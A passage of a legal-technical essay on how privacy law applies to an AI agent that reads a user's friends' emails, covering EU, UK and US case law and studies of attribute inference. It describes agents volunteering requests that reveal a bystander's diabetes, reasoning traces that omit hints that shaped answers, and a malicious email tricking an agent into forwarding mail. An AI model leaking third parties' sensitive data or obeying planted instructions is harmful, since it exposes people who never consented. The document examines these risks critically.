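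The national laws that implement the directive differ on when protection ends. A recital to the directive treats the transmission of an email as complete once the addressee collects it from the server. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2009 that the constitutional secrecy of telecommunications covers emails on a provider's server even after the recipient has read them. British law treats a message as in transmission while the system stores it, before or after delivery. In those countries, a mailbox search may be closer to interception than it is in the United States. However, the German case concerned a seizure by the authorities, while Maya is opening her own mailbox.

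Article 5(3), commonly known as the cookie rule, protects the user's device. It requires consent for storing information on the device or "gaining of access to information already stored" there, as quoted in Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines to Clarify Scope of EU Cookie Notice and Consent*. It has exceptions for transmitting a communication and for what is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has expressly requested.

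*Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023), which the EDPB adopted in final form in October 2024, treats information as "already stored" however briefly the device holds it. The EDPB thus rejects the argument that the phrase seems to offer for excluding data that exist only for a moment. Mondaq's *EDPB Reiterates Its Broad Reading of the Cookie Rule* explains that this covers information in RAM or the processor, although use that never leaves the device falls outside the rule.

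The lawyer Peter Craddock objects that this stretches the directive well beyond what the legislature intended. He suspects that the EDPB borrowed from a proposed ePrivacy Regulation that would have covered a device's processing capabilities as well as its storage. The objection is serious because lawmakers would hardly have needed to add processing if "stored" already included everything a processor handles. The guidelines do not bind courts, but national regulators sit on the EDPB, so a developer should expect them to follow its reading.

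If software on Maya's laptop takes the six calendar screenshots by copying the screen from working memory and sends them to a model elsewhere, it gains access to stored information in the EDPB's sense, even if it never saves a file. Maya asked for this, so the exception for requested services probably covers the calendar page. The exception is harder to apply to a message from her sister that pops up during the capture. If the model ran entirely on the laptop and sent nothing out, Article 5(3) would not apply. The rule protects Maya as the user of the device, but not her friends, whose phones the agent never accesses.

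### What Maya's friends can object to

Under the federal Act, the agent did not intercept the 40 emails, because they were already in Maya's mailbox when it searched for them. Maya's consent would be a defence anyway. A separate US law, the Stored Communications Act, protects mail held by a provider, but it lets the recipient authorise access. The friends' claim under section 631 is also weak, since nobody read the emails while they were being sent or received.

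A friend might reply that the emails travelled again when the mail service returned them to the assistant's server. That is a new transmission, but the server was its intended recipient, so the friend would have to argue that the original message was still on its way. That argument is unlikely to succeed under the strict reading of "while".

Suppose Maya instead tells the assistant to watch her inbox and sort each email as it comes in. Her consent is still enough under federal law. In California, her friend's lack of consent now matters, and the outcome could depend on details that neither woman can see. If the mail service delivers the email before notifying the assistant, the developer can argue that the email was no longer in transit, even if the assistant reads it within a second. If the assistant reads the email before it reaches the mailbox, the facts are much closer to Google's scanning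 in 2013.

The friend would then have to show that the assistant's developer or the model provider was a third party. Under *Graham*, both could argue that they were Maya's tools, particularly if they kept nothing. Under *Javier*, the provider's ability to use the email might be enough to make it a third party, and Maya's invitation would not protect it, just as the wife's invitation did not protect the lawyer on the extension phone.

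The friend would be in the strongest position if the conversation were spoken. If Maya called her in California and let the assistant listen in, the software would process the words while they were in transit. Section 632, which Koh found inapplicable to email, could also apply. Deleting the audio at the end of the call would not mean the friend had consented.

The friend may struggle to prove harm in a federal court. She would need to identify something of hers that the agent read, and a developer who keeps no logs has no record to give her. But unlike the plaintiffs in *Thele*, she cannot remove the risk by changing a setting, because the setting is in Maya's account.

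## When the agent works out something the text does not say

Laws on processing, collection and interception protect what Maya's 40 emails contain. But a language model can combine what it reads with general knowledge and reach a conclusion that isn't in any of the emails. The friend wrote that she has hospital treatment on Tuesdays, but not that she can't come to dinner afterwards. If the agent rules out Tuesdays when it looks for an evening, it treats her as unavailable. That is new information about her, and the agent can produce it without storing anything.

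### Three ways a fact can affect a run

The friend's treatment is a stated fact because she mentions it in her email. Whether the agent copies, uses or ignores it, anyone who opens the email can check what she wrote.

A written inference is a conclusion that the agent writes down although no source contains it. For example, the agent might guess from a friend's weekly hospital visits that she has cancer, and answer "Thursday, because your friend will be tired after chemotherapy". The guess could also appear in a memory note, a message to another agent, the words sent to a booking site, or the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If the visits are actually for physiotherapy on a bad knee, the agent has made a false claim about the friend's health.

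Something can influence what the agent does without appearing in any text. For example, the agent might answer "Thursday" when no note, message or reasoning explains why.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) makes a similar division. It distinguishes seven states of information, including inferred, generated and acted upon, and each change of state raises new questions about accuracy, legal basis and retention.

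People can sometimes tell from outside that something unwritten has influenced what they receive. Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner, received Facebook advertisements clearly aimed at gay people though he had not put his sexual orientation on his profile, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. But he could not tell from the advertisements what Meta had relied on. A friend who receives an invitation for Thursday has much less reason to suspect anything.

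### Opinions and assessments are personal data

A dispute about an exam settled whether written assessments are personal data under EU law. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an open-book paper for the fourth time in 2009 and asked the accountancy body for the personal data it held about him. It sent him 17 documents but withheld his script, and the Irish Data Protection Commissioner agreed that the script was not personal data.

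The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) that "any information" in the definition of personal data covers opinions and assessments as well as objective facts, as long as the information is linked to a person by its content, purpose or effect. The examiner's comments on Nowak's exam script met all three tests, because they gave a view of his knowledge, existed to record that view, and could affect his career. The GDPR has since replaced the directive that applied in the case, but it kept the words "any information".

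If an agent writes that the friend probably has cancer, the sentence is an assessment of her and therefore her personal data, whether it is right or wrong. In *YS and Others* (2014), the same court had held that the legal analysis in a residence-permit file was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant in it were. A developer might argue from this that the agent's reasoning is only analysis. That argument may cover a remark such as "restaurants usually close on Mondays", but a guess about someone's illness is a claim about that person.

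*Nowak* is less help with a belief that influences the agent's answer but is never written down. The examiner had written his comments on the script, so the judges did not have to consider an opinion he never recorded. Their test of effect confirms that "Thursday" is the friend's personal data, since it determines when Maya will invite her. It remains open whether the belief behind "Thursday" also counts as information when it exists only as numbers on a chip during a model run.

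### Text from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using special category data unless an exception applies. In *OT* (C-184/20, 2022), the CJEU had to decide whether this prohibition covers data that reveal something sensitive only indirectly. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including details of a spouse or partner. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from it.

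The judges held that the stricter protection also covers data that reveal sensitive information indirectly, since it would otherwise lose much of its effect. The wording of Article 9 gave some support to a narrower reading, because it refers to data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs but to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" suggests a more direct link. The judges rejected this distinction, partly because the GDPR defines health data as data that "reveal" a person's state of health.

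This rule applies to the source text before anyone draws a conclusion from it. Suppose the friend had written only that she is exhausted every Tuesday and that parking at the clinic is bad. Her email would probably still be health data when it entered the context window, even if the agent inferred nothing from it.

The deduction doesn't have to be certain. In the *Lindenapotheke* case (CJEU 2024, C-21/23), a pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon. The court held that the customer's name, the delivery address and the product together counted as health data, even though the customer might have been buying for somebody else, because a degree of probability was enough.

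The CJEU's 2023 judgment in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21) rules out several defences that a developer might raise. Germany's competition authority had objected to the way Meta linked people's Facebook accounts with their visits to other websites and apps. The court held that Article 9 applies if such data allow sensitive information about a user or anyone else to be revealed, whether or not the information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. Article 9 therefore applies when an agent infers something sensitive about a bystander from her email, even if the inference is wrong.

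The CJEU also held in that judgment that if a company collects a set of ordinary and sensitive data in one go and cannot separate the items at that moment, the prohibition covers the entire set, even if only one item is sensitive, subject to the usual exceptions. Maya's mail search returns 40 emails, one of which mentions hospital treatment. The developer can argue that emails are separate items and that software could sort them before the model reads any, but the argument is much weaker if the software doesn't sort them. The calendar screenshots are closer to the situation the court described, because a medical appointment and a haircut appear in the same image.

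One objection is that almost everything now becomes sensitive. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads the three later judgments as meaning that data falls under Article 9 whenever a protected characteristic could be inferred from it. On that reading, a surname or a lunch order without pork might be enough. Better models would also make the category grow, because they may be able to infer a good deal from a text that reveals nothing to a casual reader.

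The facts of the cases support a somewhat narrower rule. A partner's name points directly to a person's sexual orientation, and a medicine has known uses. In the *Meta* case, the judges left it to the German court to check whether the data "actually allow" sensitive information to be revealed. This suggests that there must be a real link, not just a conceivable chain of guesses, though the judges did not specify in any of the cases how strong it must be. British courts need not follow these three rulings, which all came after 2020, but the earlier *Nowak* ruling is part of UK case law.

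### California asks whether an inference builds a profile

California's Consumer Privacy Act lists inferences among its examples of personal information when a business draws them "to create a profile about a consumer" that reflects things such as preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. In a 2022 opinion, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, concluded that a business must disclose these inferences when the consumer asks, even if it generated them itself, but need not reveal trade secrets about how it did so. He contrasted these inferences with working out a customer's full nine-digit postcode to deliver a parcel, which does not create a profile.

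If the assistant saves "probably has cancer" beside the friend's name, the note fits the definition well. If it uses the same guess only to write a dinner invitation, the guess is more like the postcode in Bonta's example, because the assistant uses it once for a practical purpose and builds no profile. The comparison is imperfect, since a guess about illness reveals far more than a postcode does.

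Another part of the Act comes close to applying only when a business draws inferences. Californians may tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive information, but this right does not cover information the business handles without the purpose of inferring characteristics about them. The right may therefore not apply to an agent that reads the hospital email only to find a free evening. California gives weight to the company's purpose, which the CJEU treated as irrelevant in the *Meta* case.

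| Source of the rule | Stated fact | Written inference | Unwritten influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJEU, *Nowak* | Covered as information about the friend | Covered, even if wrong | Covers the answer, but the belief behind it remains open |
| CJEU, *OT* | Covered by the stricter rules if sensitive | Covered, along with the text that permits the deduction | The text is covered whether or not the agent deduces anything |
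| CJEU, *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* | Covered, and may bring a mixed set under the stricter rules | Covered, even if wrong or unintended | As in *OT*, for bystanders too |
| California's Consumer Privacy Act | Covered if the business is large enough | Covered if it helps to build a profile | Probably not covered as an inference |

### What models can infer when someone asks them

In the standard experiment, Staab, Vero and colleagues (*Beyond Memorization*, 2023) gave language models the comments of 520 real Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes of each user, including age, income and location. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", and the model concludes that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. The first guess from GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, was right in about 85% of cases, and one of its top three guesses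 was right in about 95%.

These two measures are top-1 and top-3 accuracy. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a person from Qatar. A model that lists Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain, in that order, is wrong on top-1 accuracy and correct on top-3.

Staab and colleagues measured GPT-4's accuracy against labels from human annotators, who read the profiles and could use search engines. The 85% figure is therefore the rate at which GPT-4 agreed with those annotators, and the study had no independent human baseline for accuracy. It did find that the models were about 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper than humans, which matters because a stranger would rarely spend an hour working out where one commenter lives. Tömekçe and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on photographs people had posted online, and the best model reached 77.6% accuracy, again measured against human labels.

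Later work has largely kept this design. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) sets it out formally. The attacker places somebody's text between instructions that request particular attributes, and the score is the share of correct guesses:

accuracy for attribute a = (users whose a the model guesses correctly) / (users evaluated)

The tests in *On the Privacy of LLMs* used invented texts, and *Beyond PII* (2025) notes a shortage of real-world data for this research. The shortage is hard to fix because publishing real texts labelled with their writers' private attributes would harm those writers.

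These scores measure what a model can infer on request. Nobody asks Maya's agent what illness her friend has, and a high score does not show that it would infer this unprompted. Staab and colleagues could also score only attributes that an annotator had managed to label, which leaves out people whose comments reveal little. Some attributes are easy to guess, such as sex, where a random guess is right half the time. GPT-4 is several generations old, though, and current models are presumably better at inferring such details.

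### What agents reveal when nobody asks

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to Maya's in *InferPriv*. They invented ten people and gave an agent 27 harmless statements about one of them, on topics such as work, hobbies and purchases. They then added three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, Judaism or a low income. The agent had to answer a routine message about a hotel, a flight or a company dinner.

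A second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, saw only the reply and made up to three guesses about the sender's private attributes. The researchers repeated each task without the three records, so that lucky guesses would not count:

leakage = share of cases guessed with the records − share guessed without them

They counted only tasks that the agent could complete without using the sensitive records. The table gives the results when the agent was instructed not to overshare personal information.

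| Agent's model | Reply named the attribute | First guess correct, above control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% |

Many of the clues came from help the agent volunteered that the task did not require. In one example, an agent booking a room for a person with diabetes asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, and the recipient could guess the condition from these requests. When instructed not to overshare, most models almost stopped naming the attribute, but much of its influence on their replies remained.

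In a further test, Huang and colleagues removed the name of each attribute from the records. A tax document still listed insulin and glucose monitors, for example, but no longer contained the word "diabetes". GPT-6.1-Sol's leakage hardly changed, at 20.6% compared with 21.0% when the names were included. An agent's behaviour can evidently reveal someone's condition even when the records don't name it. The agent may not have inferred the condition itself, though, because a reply that mentions insulin could let the recipient infer it.

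The researchers sampled five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them gave the attribute away, because nobody can take back a disclosure. Leaving the control runs aside, a reported 21% could therefore mean that a single reply leaks anywhere from about 4% to 21% of the time. They also classed a reply as naming an attribute only if it contained a word from a fixed list, so a request for a kosher meal counted as an indirect clue to Judaism, though most readers would call it a plain statement.

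The guesser was instructed to look for private attributes, which a hotel receptionist has no particular reason to do. No human guessers took part for comparison. The people were fictional, and about a tenth of each person's file concerned the sensitive attribute, whereas a real mailbox contains far more irrelevant material. The secrets also belonged to the agent's own user. An agent that keeps Maya's secrets may be more or less careful with those of a friend who has given it no instructions.

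### Looking for an inference that nobody wrote down

A developer who wants to know whether the hospital email affected the choice of Thursday can most easily check the reasoning trace, the text in which many models work through a problem before they answer. If it contains "treatment on Tuesdays, so avoid that evening", the developer has the explanation. But the trace then holds health data, so a developer who promises to keep nothing must delete the best evidence of what the agent did.

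A trace without such a sentence proves little. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Those models are old now, but the results show that a trace can omit something that affected the answer. Some providers also show developers only a summary of the reasoning.

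More reasoning doesn't remove the influence either. When Huang and colleagues raised GPT-6.1-Sol's reasoning effort from low to high, without the instruction against oversharing, the share of cases in which it named the attribute fell from 18.1% to 4.9%, but correct first guesses fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%. The model's requests still pointed to the condition, even as it named it less often.

A behavioural test avoids relying on the model's own account. The developer runs the same task many times with one sentence changed, much as researchers send employers matched job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Say that Maya's assistant suggests Tuesday in 4 of 50 runs with the hospital sentence and in 18 of 50 without it. The influence of the sentence is then

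18/50 − 4/50 = 0.28

or 28 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide in either direction only a little more than once in a thousand such comparisons.

This shows that the sentence mattered, but not what the agent inferred from it. The agent might have noted that the friend is busy on Tuesdays, or guessed that she would feel ill. A third version of the email, in which the friend writes that she teaches a class on Tuesday afternoons, can help to show which. If the agent suggests Tuesday nearly as often with this version as it does with no sentence, the health content probably made the difference.

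Such tests have practical limits. Someone must first suspect a particular sentence, and a mailbox contains thousands. Small effects also take many runs to detect. To detect a drop from 20% to 18% with the usual statistical safeguards, the developer would need about 6,000 runs of each version. Even then, the result shows how the agent tends to behave, not why it chose Thursday on the one occasion that matters to the friend. And if the test uses Maya's real emails, every run processes everyone's data again. A developer should use invented mailboxes instead, though they are less realistic.

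A developer who compares only final answers can also miss an influence. Huang and colleagues describe work by Fairoze and colleagues (2026), who trained decoders on outputs that a model had produced with known secrets in its context. The decoders could then recover private information from outputs that looked harmless. Two sets of answers that look alike to a human reader are therefore weaker evidence of no influence than they seem. Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can train a similar classifier, called a probe, on those numbers, but a successful probe shows only that the information was present, not that the model used it.

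Another possibility is information-flow control, in which software labels each piece of data and carries the label along when data are combined. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend it as the best single protection against inferences that build up over a session. The hospital email would carry a "health" label, and so would everything the model produced after reading it. The label reliably shows that the email could have influenced the answer, but not that it did, because any earlier text can affect any later word and the label therefore spreads to the whole answer.

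Despite this uncertainty, the developer can classify the run under EU law. Under *OT* the email is health data because a reader could deduce something from it, whatever the agent concluded. The uncertainty matters more to the friend if she wants to know whether her illness affected how the agent treated her. To test this herself, she would need Maya's mailbox, the same version of the model and the developer's instructions. A developer that kept nothing from the run could offer her only the results of its tests on other mailboxes.

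## Meeting the duties when nothing is kept

In the EU and the UK, reading Maya's 40 emails counts as processing even if no copy is kept after the run, so someone owes data protection duties to the people in them. Some of those duties, such as providing a copy on request, depend on having a stored copy. Others concern the decision to read the emails at all, and a developer who deletes everything still has to meet them in full.

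### Who is responsible

Maya herself probably has no duties under the GDPR. Article 2(2)(c) exempts anyone who handles data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", and a recital gives private correspondence as an example. The Court of Justice has read this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003) it did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who described her colleagues on a public website. In *Ryneš* (2014) it did not cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. Arranging a dinner with friends fits the exemption much more clearly, but Maya would lose it if the guests were clients.

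Under the same recital, the GDPR does apply to controllers and processors that provide the means for such private activities. The firm behind the assistant might therefore argue that it is only Maya's processor, since she decided to look for an evening. Processors have duties such as security, but the controller has to find a legal ground and inform people. If Maya, who is exempt, were the only controller, nobody would have to find a legal ground for using her friends' data or inform them.

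That argument has some force for a company that only stores a mailbox, but less for an agent. Under the EDPB's guidelines on these roles, only the controller may decide which data are handled, whose data they are and how long they are handled. Maya typed one sentence, but the firm's design determined that the agent would search the whole mailbox, open 40 messages and send them to a particular model provider.

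It also does not matter that the firm's staff never see the emails. In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the Court held that a Jehovah's Witnesses community could be a joint controller, with its members, of the notes they took while preaching door to door, even if the community had no access to the notes.

The Court has not yet applied these rules to an AI agent. In the summary of its January 2026 report, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists the division of roles along the supply chain as one of the new risks that agents bring. The report's main chapter, *Data protection and privacy risks*, leans towards holding suppliers responsible, because members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to govern an agent.

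The model provider is normally a processor for the run. Article 28 requires a contract with it even if the emails stay on its chips for only a few seconds. If the provider keeps logs to look for misuse, it does so partly for its own reasons and may be a controller for that step. The Court divided responsibility by operation in *Fashion ID* (2019), where a shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website shared responsibility for collecting and sending visitors' data, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. A provider that keeps nothing is therefore responsible as a controller for fewer operations.

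The table shows the likeliest roles. Contracts often assign them in advance, but the facts decide.

| Set-up | Maya | Company behind the assistant | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm's assistant on a rented model, private use | Exempt | Probably controller | Processor, possibly controller for its own logs |
| Large company's own assistant, such as Muse, private use | Exempt | Controller | The same company |
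| Assistant supplied by Maya's employer | Acts for the employer, which is the controller | Processor, or joint controller if it decides too much itself | Processor engaged by that company |
| Maya is self-employed and the guests are clients | Controller | As in the row above | As in the row above |
| Open model running only on Maya's laptop | Exempt | No role, since it handles no data | No role |

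### A legal ground for reading other people's messages

Article 6 allows processing only on one of six grounds. The firm can rely on its contract with Maya to process her own data, but not her friends' data, because they are not parties to the contract. She cannot consent for them, and the firm could hardly get consent from the 15 senders in advance, because it does not know who they are until the search returns their messages.

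The remaining candidate is legitimate interests. It requires that someone has a legitimate interest, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The interest can belong to the firm or to a third party, so the firm's wish to sell its service and Maya's wish to find a free evening both count.

Banking has a close precedent. Budgeting apps read their customers' bank statements, which name the people who have paid or received money. The EDPB called these people "silent parties" in its 2020 guidelines on payment services. It accepted that an app may handle their data on the ground of legitimate interests, but only as far as the service to the customer requires and those people could reasonably expect. The app cannot rely on the same ground to reuse the data for another purpose. Maya's correspondents are in much the same position,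 although an email usually reveals more than a payment.

Deleting the data does little to help the firm meet the necessity condition. The agent used 3 of the 40 emails, and the firm would have to show that a narrower search would not have worked about as well. Necessity isn't judged in hindsight, so the firm doesn't fail the condition just because 37 emails proved useless. But a search that opened only recent messages from the two friends might have identified the same evening.

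The ICO thinks organisations should not give an agent access to information merely because it might be useful later. Many of the people it consulted wanted users to choose beforehand which sources an agent may open for a given purpose, while others preferred wider access from the start because context helps an agent perform better. Wide access is hard to reconcile with current law, because improving an assistant in general does not make it necessary to read a stranger's email to choose one evening.

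Keeping nothing helps most when the firm weighs its interest against the senders'. There is no copy to leak or reuse, and the German judges gave immediate deletion similar weight in the number-plate case. The senders' expectations also count. Someone who writes to Maya expects her to read the message, and probably expects her mail program to index it. Fewer people expect a language model run by a company they have never heard of to read it too. As agents become common, more people will expect this, and the test will have the uncomfortable effect of protecting them less because they have got used to the practice.

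A narrow mail search that leaves no copy has a good chance of passing the assessment. The firm must make this assessment before its agent reads anything, and should write it down because Article 5(2) requires the firm to be able to show that it complied.

### The stricter rule for health data

Under the *OT* ruling, the sentence about hospital treatment is health data whatever the agent concludes from it, so the firm needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 as well as a ground under Article 6. Legitimate interests is not one of those exceptions, which include the person's explicit consent, data that she has manifestly made public, legal claims, medical care, and saving the life of someone who cannot consent. The friend told Maya about her treatment in private, and nobody asked for her consent. None of the exceptions fits, and Article 9 has no exception for data that a company deletes at once.

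Applied strictly, the rule would make the firm's processing unlawful each time its agent opened such an email. It would also apply to ordinary webmail services, which all store messages about illness, but regulators have not treated webmail as unlawful for that reason.

In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice held that Article 9 applies to search engines, but only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities, so they need to check a link only when someone asks for its removal. The firm could argue that the same limit applies to it. But a search engine's link stays online, where the person can find it and complain. Maya's friend doesn't see the agent read the text, which is gone in seconds, so a duty to check on request would never apply.

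The Court was stricter with an online marketplace in *Russmedia* (2025), after an anonymous advertisement had falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. Before publishing advertisements, the operator must identify those that contain sensitive data and check that the advertiser either is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. The ruling does not decide Maya's case, because publication to the whole world does far more harm than a private model run, but it makes it harder to argue that screening in advance is too much to ask.

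The EDPB took a similar position on payment services. If no exception applies, the provider must use technical measures to avoid processing the sensitive data, such as leaving out certain data points. Such measures are imperfect for emails, since a filter that looks for mentions of illness has to read those mentions.

The ICO asks organisations to assess whether their agent could infer and use special category data even when its purpose doesn't involve any. If it could, they need a lawful basis and an Article 9 condition, and must tell people about the possibility. Alternatively, they can restrict the agent technically. The ICO also doubts that explicit consent will work unless people have a genuine choice, such as a version of the service that runs properly without sensitive data. Bystanders whose data the agent reads are not offered that choice.

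The Digital Omnibus proposal also included an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite its developer's efforts to keep them out. The campaign group noyb, which opposes loosening the GDPR for AI, said in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* that the changes governments had approved would create "massive loopholes". Those changes are not yet law. For now, Article 9, which restricts the use of sensitive data, is the hardest duty for an agent with access to a whole mailbox to meet, and the one that deleting the data afterward helps with least.

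### Telling people who never used the assistant

When an organisation gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned, Article 14 requires it to tell that person who it is, what it does with the data and on what legal ground, where the data came from, and what rights the person has. It must do this within a month at most. Maya's run takes perhaps a minute, so the emails would be gone long before the deadline, but Article 14 does not remove the duty for that reason.

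An exception applies if informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and the firm has a good case for it. The firm has no relationship with the 15 senders, and to write to them it would have to keep addresses it would otherwise delete. Under Article 11, an organisation need not keep identifying information solely to comply with the GDPR, which supports the firm's case.

The exception applies only if the firm protects the senders' interests in other ways, which include publishing the information. The firm therefore doesn't have to write to each sender, but it does need a public notice written for people who don't use the product. The notice must give the storage period or explain how the firm sets it. "We keep nothing" would be wrong if a prompt cache holds something derived from the emails for up to a day.

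If the agent writes to the friends, the exception no longer covers them. An organisation that uses someone's data to contact that person must provide the information with the first message at the latest. A line at the foot of the dinner invitation, with a link to the notice, would meet most of this requirement.

The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when people do not know that an organisation is handling their information and so cannot exercise their rights. When Meta launched Muse in the UK, the ICO said it had told Meta that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how the product uses their data (ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026)). The wider public includes people like Maya's friends, but the ICO did not explain how someone without an account could control how Muse uses their data.

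Companies also have a duty to Maya under consumer law. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces it in the UK, said on the same day that companies must not mislead consumers about an agent or omit key information (CMA (2026)). A company that promises to keep nothing, without mentioning its caches and safety logs, could break that rule even if every model run complied with the GDPR.

Maya is the only person in the chain whom the law exempts, so she has no legal duty to tell her friends. The ICO and the CMA still advise users to think carefully before letting an agent see details of friends, family and colleagues, according to KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch*.

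### Requests about data that no longer exist

Suppose the friend suspects that an agent has read her email, and she asks the firm for her data. Article 15 entitles her to know whether the firm is processing data about her and to receive a copy. If nothing survives, the firm has nothing left to copy, correct or erase. Her rights to access, correction and erasure then have almost no practical effect, but the firm still has to answer her, normally within a month.

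The firm may not be able to answer her very well. An honest reply would be that it holds nothing about her now, that its agents read messages sent to its users, and that it cannot tell whether they read hers. A company that kept data it didn't need could tell her more.

A log without message contents would help her. In *Pankki S* (2023), a customer of a Finnish bank found out that staff had looked at his records, and asked who and why. The Court of Justice held that he could learn when they had looked and for what purpose, but not normally the employees' names. If the firm recorded that its agent had opened a message from the friend's address on Monday evening to find a free date, she could ask for that entry. However, the firm would then be keeping new personal data about her.

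Under the EDPB's guidelines on access, if her request arrives while the data still exist, for instance in a log kept for 30 days, the organisation should deal with it before the data are deleted. In the UK it is a criminal offence to erase information to keep it from someone who has asked for it and is entitled to it. A firm has a defence if the information would have been erased anyway, for example because its software clears everything on a fixed schedule.

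The right to object applies even when no copy is stored. Where a company relies on legitimate interests, people can object to the processing on grounds relating to their situation, and the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. A firm that kept nothing would have no record of the friend's objection. To respect it in future runs, the firm would have to store her address, or a coded form of it, and check every search result against it.

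The duty of accuracy also still applies. If the agent wrongly guesses that the friend has cancer and books a restaurant on that basis, it has used inaccurate data about her, even if no text remains for her to correct. The ICO points out that errors can spread from agent to agent, or into the tools they use. If the restaurant stored the mistake, she may have a right to have the restaurant correct it.

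### Assessing the risk beforehand

In a data protection impact assessment, a firm describes the processing it plans, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people and the measures against them. Article 35 requires the assessment before processing starts if a high risk is likely. Deleting the data afterwards therefore does not remove the duty, though a credible plan to delete it reduces some of the risks the firm must describe.

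A consumer agent that reads whole mailboxes will usually need a data protection impact assessment, because it handles other people's health data with new technology and potentially on a large scale. The ICO's list of cases that call for an assessment also includes invisible processing where an organisation relies on the disproportionate-effort exception and there is another risk factor, such as sensitive data. A firm that decides not to write to the 15 senders will therefore probably need an assessment for that reason alone.

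An assessment for Maya's assistant should cover what can happen during the run. For example, the agent might reveal the hospital visits to a restaurant through a search term, or a malicious email might trick it into forwarding other emails. Writing "no data retained, no impact" would be close to the mistake the police made in *Bridges*. According to Inside Privacy, the AEPD tells controllers to check whether an agent sends personal data to third parties, how reliable and traceable its outside sources are, and whether contracts and technical controls cover these exchanges.

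The duty of security applies in full while the data exist. Disclosing data to the wrong recipient is a personal data breach even if the sender kept no copy. The controller must generally report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A firm without logs may never learn of the breach, or may be unable to tell whose data were involved.

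### Decisions that matter to someone

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, so it does not apply to the dinner date. According to Inside Privacy, the AEPD judges agents by those effects and by the degree of meaningful human intervention, not by how autonomous the technology is.

The ICO gives a more serious example, a lettings company that uses an agent to assess whether a would-be tenant is reliable. Suppose the agent reads the applicant's emails and some web pages, rejects her, and deletes everything it read. In the EU, the company can make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this for decisions that don't involve special category data. Both systems entitle her to contest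 the result and have a human review it.

Here, keeping nothing works against her. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the company behind the check must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. A lettings company that has deleted the agent's sources cannot give that explanation, and a human reviewer would have no sources to check. If one of the pages described a different person with the same name, nobody could find the mistake.

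In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court treated a credit score as a decision in itself under Article 22 where a bank relied heavily on it. An agent that only recommends rejection may also fall under the rule if staff routinely follow its advice.

The GDPR allows personal data to be stored for as long as the purpose requires, and letting someone challenge a decision is a legitimate purpose. A company whose agents reject tenants should therefore keep the material behind each rejection for a set period, while the maker of Maya's assistant has no comparable reason to keep 40 emails.

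### What regulators said in 2026, and with what force

Regulators published a good deal about agents in 2026. Much of it shows how enforcement bodies interpret existing legal duties, and none of it created new ones.

The ICO published its report on 8 January, according to Skadden's *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026). The report has the least formal weight of the ICO's documents because, as Inside Privacy noted, the ICO describes it in its text as neither "guidance" nor "formal regulatory expectations". In May the ICO (2026) promised dedicated guidance on agents and a code of practice on AI.

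On 8 October the ICO opened a call for evidence that went further. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document that sets out the ICO's expectations under six themes. The document is not binding either, but the responses will inform the code. The code will be statutory, so the ICO will take it into account when enforcing the law. Richard Nevinson of the ICO said that day that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

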